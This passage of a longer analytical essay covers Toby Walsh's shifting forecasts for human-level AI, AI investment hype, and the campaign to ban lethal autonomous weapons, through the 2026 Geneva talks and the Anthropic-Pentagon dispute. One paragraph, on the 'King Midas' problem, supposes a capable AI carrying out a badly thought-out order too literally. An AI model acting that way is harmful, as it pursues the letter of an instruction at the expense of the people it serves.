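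Both men have an obvious interest in AI's success, but company leaders' forecasts have so far been only a little too early. Todd found that, at worst, things took three times as long as leaders predicted. If Hassabis were wrong by that much, AGI would arrive by about 2035, still 27 years before 2062. Todd's rule comes from predictions about the next few months, though, and may not hold for longer ones.

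### How Walsh changed his mind

Walsh's estimates first moved later, then earlier. In his paper on the singularity he had guessed that machines would overtake people in thirty or forty years, or by the mid-2050s at the latest. His next date was 2062. Walsh (2021), in *The World in 2062*, the foreword to a handbook, wrote that he and most AI researchers thought it "might take between 50 and 100 years", which from 2021 means 2071 at the earliest. His only reference for this was the book *2062*, although the year in its title was then just 41 years away. He explained that AI was still narrow and tended to be brittle and fail in strange ways.

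OpenAI released ChatGPT sixteen months later. Walsh's next book, *Faking It* (2023), is about how AI imitates human intelligence and how that imitation deceives people. He was more impressed by July 2025, when he wrote in *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (Walsh, 2025) that "the speed and scale of change" had surprised him most and that the enormous investment in AI was paying off. He now thought it reasonable to suppose that machines would match human intelligence in our children's lifetime, and perhaps "in our own lifetime".

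The part about his own generation is a revision, since Walsh would be in his late nineties in 2062, but the part about children hardly changes anything, because a daughter born in about 2008 would be in her fifties by then. He has avoided naming a new year. He still complained about hype, and pointed out in the same article that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "has a lot to gain by talking up" its technology.

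Walsh's tone has changed more than his predicted dates. In 2018 he put the odds of robots wiping out humanity at virtually nil, according to Mal Warwick on Books. Bill Browne writes in The Point's *Build God, then we'll talk* (2026) that Walsh's book *God AI* (2026) explains why people are right to worry about extinction. Browne adds that Walsh gives several reasons why machines might never reach human level but expects them to surpass it anyway, "probably within this lifetime". Walsh titled his February 2026 speech at Australia's National Press Club "AI: doom or boom?", but told the audience it should have been "boom AND doom", according to UNSW's *'Dangerously unprepared'* (2026). Much of the speech was about harm that AI was already doing, from scam advertisements to chatbots that encourage suicidal teenagers.

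He also now uses AI in his own work. In August 2026 he said in Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Experte Toby Walsh* (2026) that it helps him prove theories, and that scientists who don't use it will fall behind, like astronomers who do without the largest telescope.

In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an extract from *God AI*, Walsh and Osborne (2026) consider what could happen if someone gives an advanced AI a badly thought-out instruction. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and could then no longer eat. Walsh made much the same point to DW in 2019, when he said that people don't always think through what they tell machines to do. Back then he blamed the stupidity of machines, but now he worries that a capable one might carry out a foolish order too well.

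### What the companies are worth

Walsh's complaint about hype is now partly about money. *God AI* discusses what The Point calls the "wasteful AI investment bubble", and he discussed why companies spend billions they cannot yet recoup in *AI Safety Expert*, an interview for Straight Talk with Mark Bouris. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* likewise finds inflated valuations and "AI washing" (passing off ordinary products as AI), alongside real technical breakthroughs.

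Revenue has so far grown faster than even enthusiasts expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. It is therefore hard to argue that customers don't want the product. But valuations depend on future profits, and revenue is weak evidence of those if each new model costs more to train than the last. Even human-level AI might not justify the valuations. If several companies built it at about the same time, competition could push the price of its work down towards the cost of the electricity and processors, and most of the benefit would go to its users.

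## Whether to ban lethal autonomous weapons

In November 2017, Walsh wrote in The Conversation that he was "most worried not about smart AI but stupid AI," because he thought no computer of the time could correctly decide when a drone should fire its missile.

Walsh expected autonomous weapons to improve, but he would then worry less about their mistakes and more about the power they give their owners. A weapon that reliably hits the people its owner wants to kill lets the owner kill more of them with less help. Both concerns apply even to weapons that are not superintelligent and do not understand what a war is.

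### Three letters and a boycott

Walsh and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell announced the first open letter in July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, hosted the letter. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that the first signatories included more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers. By January 2016 the number was 3,037, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that campaign for a ban.

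The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because armies could mass-produce them without any rare materials. It called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control, a standard from arms control talks, requires a person to exercise real judgement over each use of force.

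The proposed ban is narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. It excludes defensive weapons and weapons whose targets people choose, such as cruise missiles. Walsh (2015), in *Why we should ban killer robots*, was happy for navies to keep the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because a supersonic missile leaves no time to consult a person. But he wanted to ban a Samsung sentry robot on the border between the two Koreas, which he said could kill an intruder from four kilometres away. A gun that guards a border is hard to class as offensive, so it seems to matter more that the sentry robot shoots at people rather than missiles.

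Company founders joined the campaign in August 2017, when Walsh released a letter in Melbourne signed by 116 of them from 26 countries, IEEE Spectrum reported. UNSW (2017) counted 137 by November. The signatories included Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than the press release, which called for a ban. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders only "implore" governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", a request that is easier for a company to sign than a call for a ban. Google, which owns Hassabis's DeepMind, dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

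The letter Walsh organised to Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, in November 2017 was more explicit. Its 122 signatories, all AI and robotics academics in Australia, asked the country to become the twentieth to support a ban and to help negotiate a treaty. Hundreds of Canadian researchers sent their own prime minister a similar request at the same time. Walsh's web page on the letter, *Open Letter to PM of Australia*, summarises the reply from the foreign minister, Julie Bishop. She considered a ban premature, but promised legal reviews of new weapons and said there would always be "human interaction" with autonomous ones. This is a much weaker promise than human control, because merely switching a weapon on would count as interaction.

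In 2018 Walsh and 56 other researchers threatened to boycott KAIST, South Korea's leading research university. KAIST had opened a centre for AI and defence in February with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and the Korean press reported that it would join a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Walsh said in Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* that he had been asking KAIST about the centre since early March, and had heard that it was working on four autonomous weapons, including a submarine. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), the researchers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its projects until Shin promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

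KAIST denied that it had ever intended to develop such weapons and gave the promise the researchers wanted. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* reported that the researchers then ended the boycott. This was the campaign's clearest success, because the researchers got what they had asked for. But they had asked only for an assurance, without inspections, and KAIST did not have to close the centre or end its partnership with Hanwha. A university also needs foreign colleagues far more than a defence ministry does.

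### The case for a ban

The moral argument is that no machine should decide who dies. Christof Heyns, a human rights investigator for the United Nations, put it to the UN's Human Rights Council in 2013. Before a person is killed in war, somebody is supposed to judge that this person is a legitimate target at that moment. A machine can sort people into categories, but it doesn't understand what killing takes from them, and it can't decide to show mercy. Russell (2022) recalls that Human Rights Watch, when it tried to recruit him in February 2013, similarly argued that robots would lack the compassion that can stop a soldier from killing civilians.

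This objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, but it is the argument least likely to change anyone's mind. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and few governments think that makes artillery immoral. People who feel that being killed by an algorithm is a special kind of insult will want a ban, but they would need casualty figures to persuade someone who cares only about how many civilians die.

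The argument about responsibility relies less on intuition. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer robots* (2007) that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not have predicted the attack, because they built the aircraft to make its own choices. The commander didn't order the attack and couldn't have stopped it. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

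Sparrow's argument works best for machines much cleverer than the ones Walsh feared. If a commander releases a crude drone over a crowded town, knowing that it misidentifies one person in twenty, the commander is reckless and a court could say so. Crude weapons therefore leave less of a gap in responsibility than Sparrow suggests, though prosecutors might still struggle when the commander and the manufacturer blame each other.

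The campaigners are more persuasive about how many weapons one person could control. Ten thousand remotely piloted drones need a great many pilots, any of whom might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, while one person could launch ten thousand autonomous drones. "One programmer will be able to control a whole army," Walsh said in the 2017 UNSW release. Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reports that Russell has suggested a single person could kill many thousands with tiny antipersonnel robots, and that the US military tested an unarmed swarm of more than 100 micro drones in 2016. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell writes that all the component technologies existed by 2015 and would not be difficult to combine.

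Stupid AI is good enough for mass killing, since a militia that wants to kill everyone in a district doesn't need drones that can tell soldiers from civilians. Walsh weakens a good argument when he says that governments have banned every other weapon of mass destruction, "even nuclear weapons". No country that has nuclear weapons has joined the treaty that prohibits them.

The last step is the arms race. If one army's drones fire on their own and its enemy's must wait for a person to approve each shot, the enemy will lose many of the exchanges. It then has a strong reason to remove human approval too. Once it does, neither army has an advantage, and both have less control over what their weapons do. The 2015 signatories thought such a race "virtually inevitable" once any major power pushed ahead. By the time of the KAIST boycott, Walsh told the Future of Life Institute (2018), "That arms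 race has begun." He was probably right, which makes a ban harder to achieve because governments now have programmes to give up.

### What the ban on blinding lasers proves

Campaigners often cite the ban on lasers designed specifically to blind people permanently. States adopted it in 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons, and it took effect in 1998. Walsh points out that no arms company sells these lasers and that nobody would find one in Syria, although the technology still exists. He credits stigma and hopes it could keep companies away from autonomous weapons too.

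The United States, Russia and China all accepted the protocol, which is evidence that major powers can give up a weapon before they have used it. But they gave up very little, because an army without blinding lasers can still shoot people. Giving up autonomous drones would be harder, because an army that relies on remotely piloted drones is at a serious disadvantage if its enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

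A blinding laser also has a recognisable purpose, whereas an autonomous drone may differ from a piloted one only in its software. An army could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then install an update the next day that removes this requirement.

Landmines are a closer comparison, because many armies relied on them. Walsh cites the 1997 Ottawa Treaty as an imperfect ban that was worth having, since states have destroyed 40 million mines and fewer children have lost limbs. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared Russia.

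### Whether robots would obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues on humanitarian grounds against an early ban. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he starts from the "rather dismal record" of human soldiers, who take revenge for dead friends, misunderstand vague orders, panic, and sometimes enjoy killing. A robot has none of these motives. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure of a target, in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot first. It could instantly combine information from many sensors, and it could record what the soldiers next to it did, who might behave better as a result.

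Arkin argues that if robots eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, there may be a moral duty to use them. He admits that robots still had trouble identifying legitimate targets and recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded. He thinks campaigners would do better to ask for a moratorium while research continues, though he isn't against a ban in principle.

Walsh replied in 2015 that nobody knew how to build an ethical robot, that learning how would take decades, and that an enemy could hack one anyway. He also cited leaked documents suggesting that nearly nine in ten people killed by American drone strikes were not the intended targets. He expected the figure to get "much worse" with a computer in charge. The documents don't support that prediction, because they are about strikes that people approved. They are at least as good an argument for Arkin's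 view that people are bad at making these decisions.

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh gave a better reply in IEEE Spectrum that August. They pointed out that the humanitarian case assumes both that soldiers of law-abiding countries break the rules so often that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists would program their robots to obey those rules. Arkin may be right about what a conscientious army could do with a very good robot, but the same factories would supply less conscientious buyers, who could delete a robot's restraint more easily than they could train it out of a soldier.

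This reply doesn't fully answer Arkin, because a warlord might ignore a ban as readily as the laws of war. It depends on a ban making the weapons scarcer. That seems likely for sophisticated weapons, which need a large manufacturer, but unlikely for a hobby drone with a grenade attached.

### Whether a ban could work

Evan Ackerman, a journalist at IEEE Spectrum, argued in response to the 2015 letter that nobody could enforce a ban. In the passages that Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* quotes, he points out that companies want delivery quadcopters with longer endurance, more autonomy and bigger payloads, and that armies want the same things. He argues that because nobody is going to stop that research, people can't prevent armed robots from existing and should concentrate on making them ethical.

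Ackerman thought this might be fairly simple. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* reproduces his list of questions that a robot's sensors could answer, such as whether the target has a weapon and whether it is pointing at the robot. Human Rights Watch had raised the difficulty with Russell two years earlier, when it described children playing with toy guns. Ackerman also compares the robots to self-driving cars, which would be worth having if they were even 5 per cent safer than human drivers. The comparison overlooks that an enemy would try to fool the robots, which other motorists don't generally do to self-driving cars.

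Walsh agrees with Ackerman that nobody can stop the technology, but he wants governments to make its use in lethal autonomous weapons unacceptable, as they did with chemical weapons while keeping the chemical industry. This is a good answer to the claim that a ban is pointless, because a law can reduce the use of these weapons without eliminating it. It is a weaker answer to the threat of terrorism, because a small group could assemble a few autonomous drones from commercial parts whatever governments sign, although a treaty might well stop it from buying ten thousand.

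Governments also object that autonomous weapons are hard to define. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* calls autonomy "a matter of degree". Israel's Harpy drone, for example, can circle over an area for hours, then find and destroy a radar without further instructions. A treaty could prohibit autonomous attacks on people and regulate the rest, including attacks on machines such as radars. Some weapons like the Harpy would be hard to classify because radars have crews, but laws routinely draw workable lines along a continuum.

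Verification is a more serious problem because the forbidden part is software, which is also why lasers are a poor precedent. Inspectors could ask armies to keep records showing who approved each strike, but a government that cheats can forge them, and few governments would show an adversary the code in their weapons.

By 2019, 26 governments supported a ban, or 28 with Palestine and the Vatican, according to Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban ‘Killer Robots’?* (2019). China was one of them, but it wanted to prohibit only the use of the weapons, not their development or production. A country could comply with that rule and still have a stockpile ready when a war began, which gives its rivals reason to distrust it. The United States, Russia and Britain were not among the supporters. Walsh's appeal to stigma has more force with companies that worry about their reputation than with an army that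 thinks it is about to lose.

### The talks in Geneva

States began informal talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014 and formal ones in November 2017. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a treaty. Russell writes that in 2021 the United States proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" instead of a treaty.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, although its resolutions don't bind anyone. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 156 states supported a similar resolution in committee and five opposed it, including Russia and, this time, the United States.

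Supporters of a treaty hoped that negotiations would begin at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Ministers and UN officials met in New York that September to demand this, the Future of Life Institute reported. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the effort, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The effort failed on 21 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes how opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the 128 members from authorising treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said that the existing laws of war were enough.

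Those laws already forbid an army to attack civilians deliberately or to use a weapon that can't distinguish them from soldiers. They don't specify how much of the decision a person must make, which is what most of the states at the conference wanted to settle.

The delegates agreed instead that a group of experts would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Thöni's description is generous, because the states that blocked a treaty this year can block it again in 2028. The 98 could negotiate one without them, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. They would have a treaty sooner, but it would not bind the armies most likely to build the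 weapons.

### The battlefield and the Pentagon

Evidence that lethal autonomous weapons have been used in war is ambiguous. The UN's panel of experts on Libya wrote in 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020. The Kargu-2 could attack without a data link to its operator, but the panel did not establish that it had chosen its own targets or killed anyone. In Ukraine, some drones keep steering towards a target after jamming has cut them off from the pilot. The pilot has usually picked the target, so these drones don't quite meet the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. A software change could let them choose targets themselves, and an investigator looking at the wreckage would have trouble telling whether they had.

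In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was already using the company's Claude models, disputed the same line. The Pentagon set a deadline for Anthropic to let it use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day matter for national defence. Pentagon officials answered that they had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should not dictate what the armed forces may lawfully do. When the deadline passed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits.

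The Pentagon had a reasonable point about authority, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. But "lawful" was a weak safeguard, because American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons and the military's own policy requires only "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, a term officials can redefine. Amodei's objection was essentially Walsh's complaint about stupid AI, and it will no longer apply if the models become reliable. Tegmark urged lawmakers to put the limits into law, according to PulseAugur's *Future of Life Institute urges lawmakers to ban autonomous weapons*, an AI-written summary of his statement. A law would at least apply to every supplier, whereas the Pentagon can replace a company that refuses.
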